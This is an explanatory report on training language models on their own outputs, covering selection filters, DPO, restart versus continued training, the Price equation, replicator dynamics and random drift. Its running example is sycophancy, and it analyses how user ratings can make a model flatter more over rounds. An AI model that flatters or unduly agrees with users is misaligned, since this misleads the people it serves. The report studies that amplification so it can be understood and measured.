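# Selection and imitation in training AI models on their own outputs

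## How a model is trained on its own outputs

Self-generated training means training a language model on text written by the model itself or by the version just before it. Developers do this largely because good human-written examples are scarce and expensive, while a model can produce millions of answers. It also happens by accident, since the web pages used to train new models increasingly contain text written by older ones.

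Suppose a model flatters the user in one answer out of ten, and its developers train it on ten thousand of its own answers. The new model could flatter more often, less often or at the same rate, and the result may depend on whether someone selected among the answers, for instance by keeping the ones users liked, or used them all. Intuition is a poor guide, because copying should leave the rate unchanged, yet people also worry that a bias fed back into training will grow. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) examines nearly this question in chains of models, with sycophancy (the research term for flattery and undue agreement) as one of seven traits.

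### The loop

One cycle of self-generated training is a round, and it runs as follows.

1. The developers assemble prompts, such as maths problems, programming tasks or requests for advice.
2. The current model writes one or more answers to each prompt.
3. The developers may then apply selection, meaning any step that gives some answers more weight in training than others because of what they contain. A program can check answers against a key, or a person or another model can rank them.
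4. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters, its weights, so that the remaining answers become more probable.
5. The newly trained model writes the answers for the next round.

A loop that skips step 3, the filter, is plain imitation. As an example of the filter's effect, suppose 10% of the model's answers are flattering, and users' ratings cause these answers to survive twice as often as the rest. Flattering answers then make up 18% of the training data. Each has a fitness of 1.8, meaning it has 1.8 times the weight of the average answer.

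The best-known methods differ mainly in how they select the outputs to train on. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws several solutions per problem and trains on the correct ones. STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner", keeps the worked solutions that reach the right answer and lets the model retry the problems it failed with the answer as a hint. Expert iteration uses a search procedure to find better answers than the model gives unaided, then trains the model to imitate them. Self-rewarding models grade their own answers. The simple self-distillation in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) selects the least. It trains on one raw answer per programming problem and discards only empty replies and one-line stubs.

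### What training does to the probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given example answers. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each token in the example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token given probability 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, and one given 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Averaged over a dataset, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If a tenth of the training answers contain flattery, so will about a tenth of the best-fitting model's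 answers.

Zhang and colleagues make this point more precise. When a model trains on samples drawn from its own unmodified probabilities, the expected first update is exactly zero, because the pushes towards the various sampled tokens cancel out on average. On average, then, plain imitation would not change how often the model flatters, but a real batch of a thousand answers might contain 92 flattering ones or 109. Real networks also don't fit their data perfectly, and developers often alter the probabilities before sampling.

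They do so with two kinds of setting. Temperature, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it. Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Suppose that after the words "Your essay is" only three tokens are possible:

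| Sampling setting | "good" | "uneven" | "brilliant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78.3% | 19.6% | 2.2% |
| Temperature 2 | 47.3% | 33.4% | 19.3% |
| Temperature 2, then top-k with k = 2 | 58.6% | 41.4% | 0% |

The software that Zhang and colleagues used applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p, so temperature affects which tokens top-p removes. A top-p threshold of 0.85 removes "brilliant" at temperature 1, where the other two tokens have a combined probability of 0.90, but keeps it at temperature 2, where their combined probability is only 0.81.

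SFT on such samples moves the model towards the altered probabilities. The flattering word now makes up 2%, 19% or none of the training data, although nobody has read the answers. Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether this counts as selection.

### Learning from comparisons and rewards

SFT gives a model examples of what to write but none of what to avoid. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts instruction fine-tuning, which works token by token, with preference methods, which adjust the response as a whole and also supply negative feedback.

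Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, learns from pairs. Each pair holds a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B to the same prompt. Write r(A) for the probability the model in training gives to A, divided by the probability a fixed reference model gives it. The loss for the pair is

−log σ( β [ log r(A) − log r(B) ] )

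where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly training penalises departures from the reference. Lowering this loss raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The update is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

Preference pairs can be built without anyone judging the answers. In the DPO experiments of Roe and colleagues, the preferred answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, to simulate users who consistently prefer newer outputs. Training on these pairs reinforces whatever distinguishes the latest model from the original, including any slight increase in flattery.

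In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers during training, each answer receives a reward, and updates to the model make high-reward answers more probable. Reinforcement learning usually samples new answers as the model is updated, whereas the round-based loop collects a fixed batch of answers before training on it.

### Restarting or continuing

At step 4 the developers must decide which weights to train. They can restart from the original model each time, or continue from the weights that the last round produced. With M₀ for the original model and Dₙ for the answers that model Mₙ₋₁ wrote, the options are:

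- restarting: Mₙ = train(M₀, Dₙ)
- continuing: Mₙ = train(Mₙ₋₁, Dₙ)

When developers restart from the original model each round, a habit can pass to the next model only if it leaves a trace in this round's answers. When they continue training the latest model, earlier changes stay in the weights unless later training undoes them, so small changes in the same direction can add up.

Researchers working on reasoning have long restarted training from the original model. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu et al., 2022) did so in every round to avoid overfitting. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) did the same with a generate-and-filter loop for maths and code. It reports that, compared with continuing from the previous round's model, restarting gave similar performance on the training tasks and much better transfer to other tasks. The practice continues in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report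 on a vision-language model for physical-world agents, which describes sampling four candidate solutions per query from a version trained by reinforcement learning, filtering them, and then retraining from the pretraining checkpoint.

Direct comparisons mostly favour restarting from the base model, by varying margins. In *Interactive Evolution* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 58.7% across agent, maths and logic tasks with restarts and 53.3% without. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025), a model trained from an already fine-tuned checkpoint averaged 96% of the performance of one trained from the base model.

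Restarting from the base model may do better than continuing from the latest one mostly because it keeps the old data, and only slightly because it resets the weights. In a comparison on grade-school maths problems in *SELF* (2023), restarting with the data from all rounds gained 3.2 percentage points over the base model. Continuing gained 2.7 points with data from the same rounds combined, and only 0.4 when each round trained on its newest data alone.

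Experimenters have separated these factors in several ways. Continued training on any text changes a model, so *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) pairs its continuing chain with a second chain that starts from the same model and has the same token budget, but trains on fresh human text in every round. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) includes the opposite control. The experimenters reset a student to the initial weights and trained it on answers from a frozen model that had already been through self-training, so the student received the data without inheriting the parameters. *Break Step* (2026), a study of how repeated self-training reduces diversity, restarts from clean weights in every generation and adds one continuing chain for comparison.

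For a trait like flattery, it also matters whether the original model already had it. Roe and colleagues began with an ordinary model and instilled each trait by fine-tuning on a small seed set of examples. Each of their SFT rounds then restarted from the ordinary model, before the seeding, so the trait could survive only if each round's answers displayed it strongly enough to teach it again. In their main DPO runs, the weights carried over between rounds, and this was the only setting in which traits grew reliably. If a developer's original model already flatters, every restart brings the flattery back.

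### Capabilities and dispositions

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Disposition is another word for propensity. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the difference between capability and propensity with a misconception that half the population believes. A model should be aware of it but should not assert it in half of its answers.

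Researchers commonly use two scores to measure capabilities on tasks with checkable answers. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of coverage.

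Pass@1 and pass@64 can move in opposite directions. On a test of two problems, a model that solves one in 50% of attempts and the other in 5% has a pass@1 of 27.5% and a pass@64 of about 98%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@64 falls to 50%. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes this pattern in reinforcement learning to problems whose correct solutions are rare. With small batches of samples, training may seldom encounter a correct solution to reinforce, and updates from other problems can make correct solutions even rarer. Sampling settings also affect the scores. For an early code model with 679 million parameters, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the best temperature as 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

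Dispositions need different treatment from capabilities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that more capability never hurts performance, whereas a disposition can be too strong or too weak. They give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A system that is too risk-averse takes the $10, and one that is not risk-averse enough takes the 1% chance of $500.

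Results about capabilities do not settle what happens to dispositions such as flattery. Maths answers can be checked against a key, so filtering for correctness pushes the model in a known direction. Without such a key for flattery, a filter may have to rely on user ratings, and users may rate flattering answers highly as well as helpful ones. Even without a filter, training that concentrates probability on a model's most common answer improves pass@1 wherever that answer is right. The same training would make flattery rarer in a model that flatters occasionally and more common in one that flatters most of the time, and a maths score would not measure either change.

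The experiments also had different results, and no one could have predicted either from the other. Zhang and colleagues found that models became better at programming by training on their own unchecked answers. When Roe and colleagues had models imitate their predecessors' unchecked answers, the seeded traits mostly held steady or faded.

Most of the evidence concerns capabilities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues observe that AI evaluation in general has concentrated on them, and the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a model's repeated enhancement of its own capabilities. Few studies examine dispositions. Before Roe and colleagues' work, the nearest precedent was a 2025 experiment on political bias in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and nobody had tracked a broad set of traits over repeated rounds of training.

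### Three explanations of the change

Researchers have proposed three explanations for how a model changes when it trains on its own outputs, and they have different implications for whether it becomes more flattering. The first is selection, in which the filter causes the change. Flattery spreads if flattering answers receive more than average weight, by an amount given by the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The second is chance, which Riis (2026) considers alongside selection in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*. Under plain imitation, random variation in finite samples causes drift, which leaves the expected rate of flattery unchanged but makes the actual rate fluctuate and can eliminate rare forms permanently. The third is transmission bias, in which the learner distorts what it copies in a consistent direction, so flattery rises or falls over the rounds towards whatever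 the model was already inclined to produce.

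## The case that selection drives the change

According to the selection view, filtering the outputs changes the model, while imitation alone should leave it unchanged apart from random variation. Both claims follow from a few lines of algebra, which can also be used to predict how fast a trait such as flattery should spread.

### Why copying has no direction of its own

SFT works by computing a gradient, which lists how a small change in each of the model's parameters would alter the log-probability of a training answer. Training then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that raises it. Write p(y) for the probability the model gives to answer y, and ∇ for the gradient. When a model trains on its own answers, y turns up in the data with probability p(y), so the average gradient is

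Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y)

By the rules of calculus, ∇ log p(y) equals ∇p(y) / p(y). The two factors of p(y) cancel, which leaves

Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe plain imitation as a fixed point of training.

The flattery example shows how the pushes cancel. Suppose the model flatters at a rate p = σ(z), where z is a single parameter and σ is the logistic function. Each flattering training answer then pushes z up by 1 − p, and each other answer pushes it down by p. At a rate of 10%, one answer in ten pushes up by 0.9 and nine in ten push down by 0.1. The average push is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0, because the rarer answers each have a larger effect but there are fewer of them.

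A single batch will usually give a nonzero gradient. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of this gradient noise is inversely proportional to the number of answers in the batch.

### What a filter adds

Now suppose that the developers throw some answers away and train on the rest. Let A be the probability that an answer from the model passes the filter. Among the accepted answers, y has probability p(y) / A, so the average gradient becomes

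Σ (p(y) / A) ∇ log p(y) = (1 / A) Σ ∇p(y) = ∇A / A = ∇ log A

where the sums run over accepted answers only. The probabilities of the accepted answers don't have to add up to one, so nothing forces the result to zero. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, use this derivation to show that training on accepted samples follows the gradient of the log of the acceptance probability. The developers may think of the procedure as copying good examples, but on average each step makes the model more likely to pass the filter.

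Huang and colleagues extend the result to graded rewards by treating each reward as a probability of acceptance, so it also covers filters that favor some kinds of answer without a strict rule. Suppose a filter accepts 60% of flattering answers and 40% of other answers. If one answer in ten is flattering, the overall acceptance rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 42%. The average push on z is now (0.06 × 0.9 − 0.36 × 0.1) / 0.42, or about +0.043.

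This makes filtered imitation a form of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992, multiplies each answer's gradient by that answer's reward. If accepted answers earn 1 and rejected answers earn 0, its average update for a prompt is ∇A. Filtered imitation gives ∇A / A, which points the same way but is larger when acceptance is rare. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) places STaR and the generate-and-filter loop of Singh and colleagues in this family, as SFT weighted by reward. It adds that these methods are stable because they leave out negative examples, which can push a model's probabilities down without limit. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for maths by a looser argument, which assumes that a right and a wrong solution give equal and opposite gradients at the steps where they differ.

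The factor of 1 / A affects which prompts the model learns most from. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how different methods weight a prompt according to how often the model already succeeds at it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of answers to the same prompt.

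| Method | What it maximises, per prompt | Weight at 50% success | Weight at 1% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | A | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO (idealised) | 2 arcsin √A | 2 | 10 |
| Filtered imitation | log A | 2 | 100 |

The weight of 100 holds only if the developers keep sampling until they find a success and count every prompt equally in training. If they stop at 16 answers per prompt and skip the prompts with no success, the weight falls to about 15. If they pool all the accepted answers, easy prompts supply more of the examples, and the weighting returns to that of REINFORCE.

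Researchers disagree about how much these weights matter. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the transformations to A itself, because a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same optimum under all of them, with all its probability on accepted answers. In practice, training stops well before that point. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compared a method that approximates log A with GRPO on two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The method matched or beat GRPO on four maths benchmarks. It also raised pass@k above the original model's level in seven of eight settings, while GRPO lowered it at large k. The choice of weights therefore seems to affect which problems a model can still solve after a realistic amount of training, even if it would make no difference in the limit.

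All of these methods need some correct answers to begin with. As Davis and Recht point out, if neither the model nor the engineer can produce one, there is nothing to train on.

### Selection as evolution

The gradient describes one small step of training. To describe a whole round, at the end of which the new model has fitted its training data, researchers can borrow the replicator update from evolutionary theory:

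new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness

Biologists usually measure fitness by the number of offspring. Here the measure is the acceptance rate, and dividing it by the mean acceptance rate gives fitness relative to the average output, as defined earlier.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers flatter the user. The filter passes 60 of these and 360 of the other 900, so the share of flattering answers rises from 10% to 14.3% (60 of 420). If the next model reproduces that share and the filter stays the same, each round multiplies the ratio of flattering to other answers by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

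| Round | Flattering answers, with filter | Expected share without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 10% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 27.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 10% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 10% |

The filter in this example is mild. It rejects four in ten flattering answers, and six in seven answers in the first round's training data contain no flattery. Even so, most answers contain flattery by the sixth round.

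The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates this kind of change from other kinds. Let z be the trait of an answer, equal to 1 if it flatters and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be its acceptance rate. Then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E[w Δz] / w̄

where w̄ is the average acceptance rate and E stands for an average over all answers. The first part is the selection term. It contains the covariance of w and z, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and is positive when answers with the trait pass more often. The second part is the transmission term. In biology, Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring. Here it is the difference between a training answer and what the model goes on to write after learning from it.

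For the first round of the example, the average of w × z is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the product of the averages is 0.42 × 0.1 = 0.042, so the covariance is 0.018. Dividing this by the average acceptance rate, 0.42, gives 0.043, which matches both the rise of 4.3 percentage points in the table and the average push on z from the gradient calculation. The two calculations agree because, for a parameter that controls only how common a trait is, the gradient of log A equals the covariance divided by the average acceptance rate.

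In these terms, the selection view is that the transmission term is close to zero and the covariance accounts for nearly all the change. Without a filter, every answer has the same w, so the expected covariance is zero and the trait should not spread. The next two sections cover views based on sampling noise, which gives finite batches a small accidental covariance, and on the transmission term.

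The covariance doesn't depend on what the raters intended. If they choose clear answers without thinking about flattery, and the clear answers also happen to be the flattering ones, flattery spreads. The later discussion of traits that selection does not target covers a related theorem about sycophancy.

### What repeated choosing leads to

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) developed the founding theory of this kind for generative models in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, with image generators in mind. Midjourney, for example, shows a user four pictures for each prompt, the user picks one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. A model that later trains on this dataset learns from outputs that people selected, even if nobody intended to train it on their preferences.

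In the theory, each output x has a reward r(x). A user sees K samples and picks one with probability proportional to e^r(x), the exponential of its reward. The next model then trains on the picks alone. When K is very large, this gives

new share of x = old share of x × e^r(x) / average of e^r

which is the replicator update with e^r as the fitness. With small K, selection is weaker, since no output can grow by more than a factor of K in a round. If flattering answers have 1.5 times the e^r of other answers, their share rises from 10% to 11.8% when users choose between two answers, to 12.9% when they choose among four, and to 14.3% in the limit.

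Repeating the large-K update for t rounds multiplies each output's original share by e^(t·r(x)), up to rescaling. The resulting distribution also solves a standard problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β has the same role as in DPO. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of choosing and copying correspond to β = 1/t, so ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1. Developers don't need to know the reward function or use the rejected outputs.

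Their main result gives a minimum rate of improvement:

new average of e^r ≥ old average of e^r + ((K − 1) / K) × Var(e^r) / e^r*

Here Var is the variance across the model's outputs and r* is the highest reward the original model can reach. The more the outputs differ in reward, the faster the average rises.

Ronald Fisher proved a similar theorem in genetics in 1930, which states that natural selection raises a population's mean fitness at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness. The Price equation gives the corresponding result for models if the trait z is fitness itself, because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. In the large-K limit, the exact gain in mean fitness each round is the variance of e^r divided by the average of e^r. Only the additive part of the variance counts in Fisher's theorem because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of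 genes, whereas a model that copies whole outputs exactly would pass on all of the variance.

Selection also uses up the variance it depends on. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the variance of e^r goes to zero over the rounds. If the original model gives the highest-reward outputs some probability, the model ends up producing only those, in their original proportions to one another. In the flattery example, the share of flattering answers grows by 4.3 percentage points in the first round and by about 10 points in the sixth, when flattering and other answers are nearly balanced. Growth slows after that. Selection can also cause a loss of diversity, so finding one after repeated self-training does not show that chance was responsible.

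Experiments in the same work illustrate the theory on small images. The experimenters started with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images, used simulated choices to select 2,500, and retrained the generator on those. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. This reward wasn't tied to a particular class, yet some classes grew at the expense of others because the classifier was more confident about them.

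Mixing in real data limits these effects. In the second experiment, the classes stayed roughly balanced when the training data contained two real images for every selected one, and the reward rose before levelling off. The theory also guarantees that if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data and the rest comes from a fixed reference distribution, the KL divergence from that reference stays below a fixed limit however many rounds the loop runs.

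### Choosers who cheat, disagree or change their minds

The original theory assumes that all users share one fixed reward. Later work relaxes this assumption in several ways. Selection still drives the outcome, but it no longer always favours what the users originally wanted.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that sends fake users to a rival's platform to pick bad outputs. A fraction φ of the choices then follows a different reward from the genuine users'. The genuine users' average reward is still guaranteed to rise if the covariance between the two rewards is positive or zero. When the covariance is negative, the average may oscillate or move away from its maximum, and adding real data doesn't restore the guarantee.

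The formula also implies that two honest groups of users who disagree can preserve a variety of outputs that a single group would eliminate. Suppose half of the users favour flattering answers by a ratio of 3 to 2, and the other half favour unflattering answers by the same ratio. While only 10% of answers flatter, the first group gives flattering answers 1.43 times the average weight and the second gives them 0.69 times. The mean is 1.06, so flattery spreads at first even though opinion is evenly divided. In the large-K limit, its share climbs slowly towards 50% and stays there.

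*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds random variation in taste, between people and from one choice to the next. The average exponentiated reward still rises and the process still converges. Without reference data, however, the end point is unstable. When two outputs have almost the same reward, a tiny change in the ratings can decide which of them takes over completely. With K candidates per choice, a reference share above (K − 1)/K of the training data guarantees stability. For four candidates that means more than 75%, which is hard to reach for developers who turned to model outputs because human text was scarce. Smaller shares may also work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessarily required.

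Users' preferences can also change in response to the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that they move a little in every round towards the features of the model's current outputs. If training uses only selected outputs, the model can stop changing only when all its remaining outputs have equal reward. Any single output can become the last one left if its initial probability in the model and users' initial preference for it are both high enough. A model that begins by flattering most users might therefore teach them to like flattery. With enough reference data, the system instead reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point. Experiments with image generators and with GPT-2 trained on news text agreed with these predictions.

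### Where the improvement comes from

Selection explains how a model can change direction, and it may also explain how a model can become more capable by training on text it could already write. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that the selected text contains extra computation. If developers draw n answers, keep the best and train on it, they teach the model to do in one attempt what previously took n attempts and a comparison. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and a checker can recognise a correct solution. The best of 16 attempts is then correct about 81% of the time. A model that learned to reproduce these selected answers exactly would have that success rate in a single attempt.

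This process adds very little new information to the model. Branwen notes that a person who picks one output from 1,024 adds less than 10 bits. The theory of Huang and colleagues gives a closely related figure. If a yes/no filter passes a fraction A of the model's answers, the KL divergence between the passing answers and the model's original distribution is −log A, which is exactly 10 bits when one answer in 1,024 passes. Branwen compares this to chess, where the rules already determine the best move in every position, so a transcript of strong play adds no information to them. But a model trained on such transcripts can play well without searching, because its weights store the results of computation that has already been done.

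People disagree about how far selection can improve a model. harsimony (2022) proposed in *Bootstrapping Language Models* that the quality of the filter sets the upper limit. If a model writes short stories and people select the best, the stories should improve until the readers can no longer tell good ones from very good ones. In the Price equation, all the stories then have the same fitness, so the covariance is zero.

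Branwen replied in the comments that this was too narrow and that it is more useful to ask where new information comes from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, has nothing much like a filter. It searches through possible moves and trains a network to predict the results, and it can keep improving as developers add computing power, because the rules of Go determine the correct answer to every question about the game. But a model can't work out the gender of a French noun it has never seen, however long it thinks. In such cases, Branwen argued, self-training can bring out an ability the model already has, but mostly only once. harsimony answered that the opponent acts as the filter in self-play, and that it discriminates well because it is always about as strong as the player.

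Both positions are consistent with the mathematics, which implies two limits. Selection stops when the filter can no longer distinguish between outputs, as harsimony proposed. It also can't raise the share of an answer the model never produces. Search and outside tools help with the second limit because they supply answers the model would almost never write on its own.

### What the zero-change result depends on

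The claim that plain imitation leaves a model unchanged on average rests on assumptions that real training often violates.

The terms in the derivation cancel only if the developers sample at temperature 1 without truncation, because otherwise the training data don't follow the model's own probabilities.

The gradient must also be taken at the parameters that produced the samples. This holds when developers continue from the latest model, at least for the first step. If they restart from the original model, the gradient is zero on average only in the first round. After that, it points from the original model towards the latest one, and the trait stays at the same level only if training closes the whole gap. If the original model flatters in 10% of answers and the latest in 30%, training that closes nine tenths of the gap produces a model that flatters in 28%, even without any filtering. Exact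 fitting is therefore much harder to achieve in loops that restart than in loops that continue.

Even when developers draw fresh samples before every step, the result holds only approximately for the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues prove that plain gradient steps leave the average parameters unchanged. The average output probabilities can still shift, by an amount that grows with the square of the step size, because they depend nonlinearly on the parameters. Many training setups also use weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step regardless of the data.

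Finally, the replicator update assumes unlimited capacity, meaning that the model can represent any distribution over outputs. This is a mild assumption for plain imitation if the next model has the same design, because the previous model already represented the required probabilities. The assumption is more serious for filtered training. A model with unlimited capacity could adjust the probability of each answer separately, so filtering its solutions to one set of maths problems would teach it nothing about any others. Real models improve on problems outside the training set because a network uses the same parameters for many answers. Selection can explain which answers become more probable during training, but explaining why the improvement carries over to new problems also requires a theory of how the model learns.

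## The case that chance drives the change

Plain imitation produces zero change on average across all the batches a model might have written. In practice, developers train on one batch, whose makeup depends partly on luck. According to the chance view, this luck can transform a model over many rounds, even if nobody prefers one answer to another.

### Luck in a finite batch

The standard model of random change in population genetics is the Wright–Fisher model, which Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher developed around 1930. It describes a population of fixed size M in which no gene variant has an advantage. Each member of the next generation copies a randomly chosen member of the current one, so some variants leave several copies and others leave none. Biologists call the resulting change genetic drift.

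Riis proves that self-generated training is exactly this process for the simplest possible language model, which knows only how often each word occurs. The model writes M words, and the next model uses the word frequencies in that text as its probabilities. If a word has frequency p in one round, then for the next round:

- expected frequency = p
- variance of the frequency = p(1 − p) / M
- chance that the word is missing = (1 − p)^M

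A missing word has probability zero from then on, so it can never return.

The same formulas apply to flattery if each new model exactly reproduces the share of flattering answers in its training batch. The square root of the variance gives the typical size of a change.

| Answers per round | Typical change in a 10% trait | Chance that a 1% form vanishes | Chance that a 0.1% form vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
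| 50 | 4.2 points | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | under 0.01% | 0.7% |

With 50 answers per round, chance typically shifts the share of a trait found in 10% of answers by about as much as the mild filter shifted flattery in the earlier example, 4.3 percentage points. With 5,000 answers, the shift is a tenth as large. Chance is as likely to lower the share as to raise it, whereas the filter always raised flattery.

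If the rounds continue long enough, every trait either disappears or spreads to all the answers. Since the expected frequency never changes, a trait that starts at 10% must take over in 10% of chains and vanish from the other 90%. How long this takes depends on M. The chance that two randomly chosen answers differ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/M per round on average, so it halves in about 34 rounds with 50 answers and in about 3,500 rounds with 5,000.

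Riis also ran the loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it. After 12 rounds in which generated text replaced the whole corpus, between 41% and 47% of the original vocabulary survived, but only 16% to 21% of the three-word sequences did. A sequence is lost more easily than a word because all its words must survive and also occur together again. When the model has lost a two-word context, it falls back on a shorter one, and its prose becomes more generic. Drift isn't always harmful. In a trial with misspellings added to Austen's text, it removed many of them, along with some of her rarer words.

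### When selection outweighs chance

Selection has an advantage over many rounds because its effects add up, while lucky and unlucky changes partly cancel. Let s be the selective advantage of flattery, meaning how much more often flattering answers pass the filter than other answers do. In the flattery example the ratio of acceptance rates was 1.5, so s is 0.5. For small s, the change after t rounds is roughly

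- from selection: s × p(1 − p) × t
- from drift: √( p(1 − p) × t / M )

Selection overtakes drift after about 1 / (M s² p(1 − p)) rounds. Drift takes on the order of M rounds to eliminate a trait or spread it everywhere. Selection therefore determines the outcome if it overtakes drift well before then, which requires (M × s)² × p(1 − p) to be well above one. For traits that are neither very rare nor nearly universal, this holds when M × s is well above one.

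In the flattery example with 50 answers per round, M × s is 25, and selection overtakes drift within about one round. A much weaker filter shows the threshold better. Suppose that 40.4% of flattering answers pass and 40% of others do, so s is 0.01. A formula that the geneticist Motoo Kimura published in 1962 gives the chance that a trait eventually takes over as (1 − e^(−2Msp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ms)). For a trait that starts at 10%:

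| Answers per round | M × s | Chance that flattery takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 15% |
| 500 | 5 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 50 | over 99.9% |

Without the filter, the chance would be 10% in every row. With 5,000 answers, the filter adds 0.09 percentage points in the first round, far less than the typical random change of 0.4 points. A developer who looked at only one round would probably miss the preference that later determines the outcome.

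Rare forms are an exception because they can disappear by chance before selection takes effect. A form that appears once per batch on average has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next round. If it has a 50% selective advantage, the chance is still 22%.

To tell whether drift caused a change, experimenters need several chains of models that start from the same model and differ only in their random draws. Drift scatters the chains around the starting rate, while selection or a consistent bias in the learner moves most of them in the same direction.

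### Publishing typical text or good text

Riis's second theorem concerns patterns that span several words. It models writers as n-gram models, which predict each word from the n − 1 words before it. Some can also look a few words ahead before choosing. They learn from a shared body of text and publish into it. Under what Riis calls descriptive publication, they apply no standard of quality, and new text mirrors the statistics of the old. Under normative publication, they check their text against a standard, such as by running a program or verifying a proof.

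Descriptive publication gradually erases every pattern too long for the short-memory models to reproduce, until looking ahead no longer helps. Normative publication can preserve longer patterns if its standard requires structure that no short-memory model could produce.

Riis measures this deeper structure by fitting a short-memory model to the text and calculating the KL divergence between the real frequencies of longer blocks of words and the frequencies the model predicts. In a text that repeats AABB forever, each letter is followed by A half the time and by B half the time, so a model that uses only the previous letter gives all eight three-letter blocks a probability of 1/8. The text contains only AAB, ABB, BBA and BAA, each with a frequency of 1/4, so the divergence is 1 bit.

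Riis compared the two kinds of publication in a simulation with five symbols, blocks of five, and models that used the two previous symbols as context. After 40 rounds, the divergence was below 0.00001 bits under descriptive publication and 2.57 bits under normative publication, out of a theoretical maximum of 4.64.

This evidence for selection is weaker than it looks. The measure detects structure, good or bad, and the simulation's "quality standard" was a randomly generated set of blocks. The writers who looked ahead supplied 80% of the new text, and in the normative run they took it directly from that fixed set. The procedure therefore resembles adding outside data more than filtering a model's own answers.

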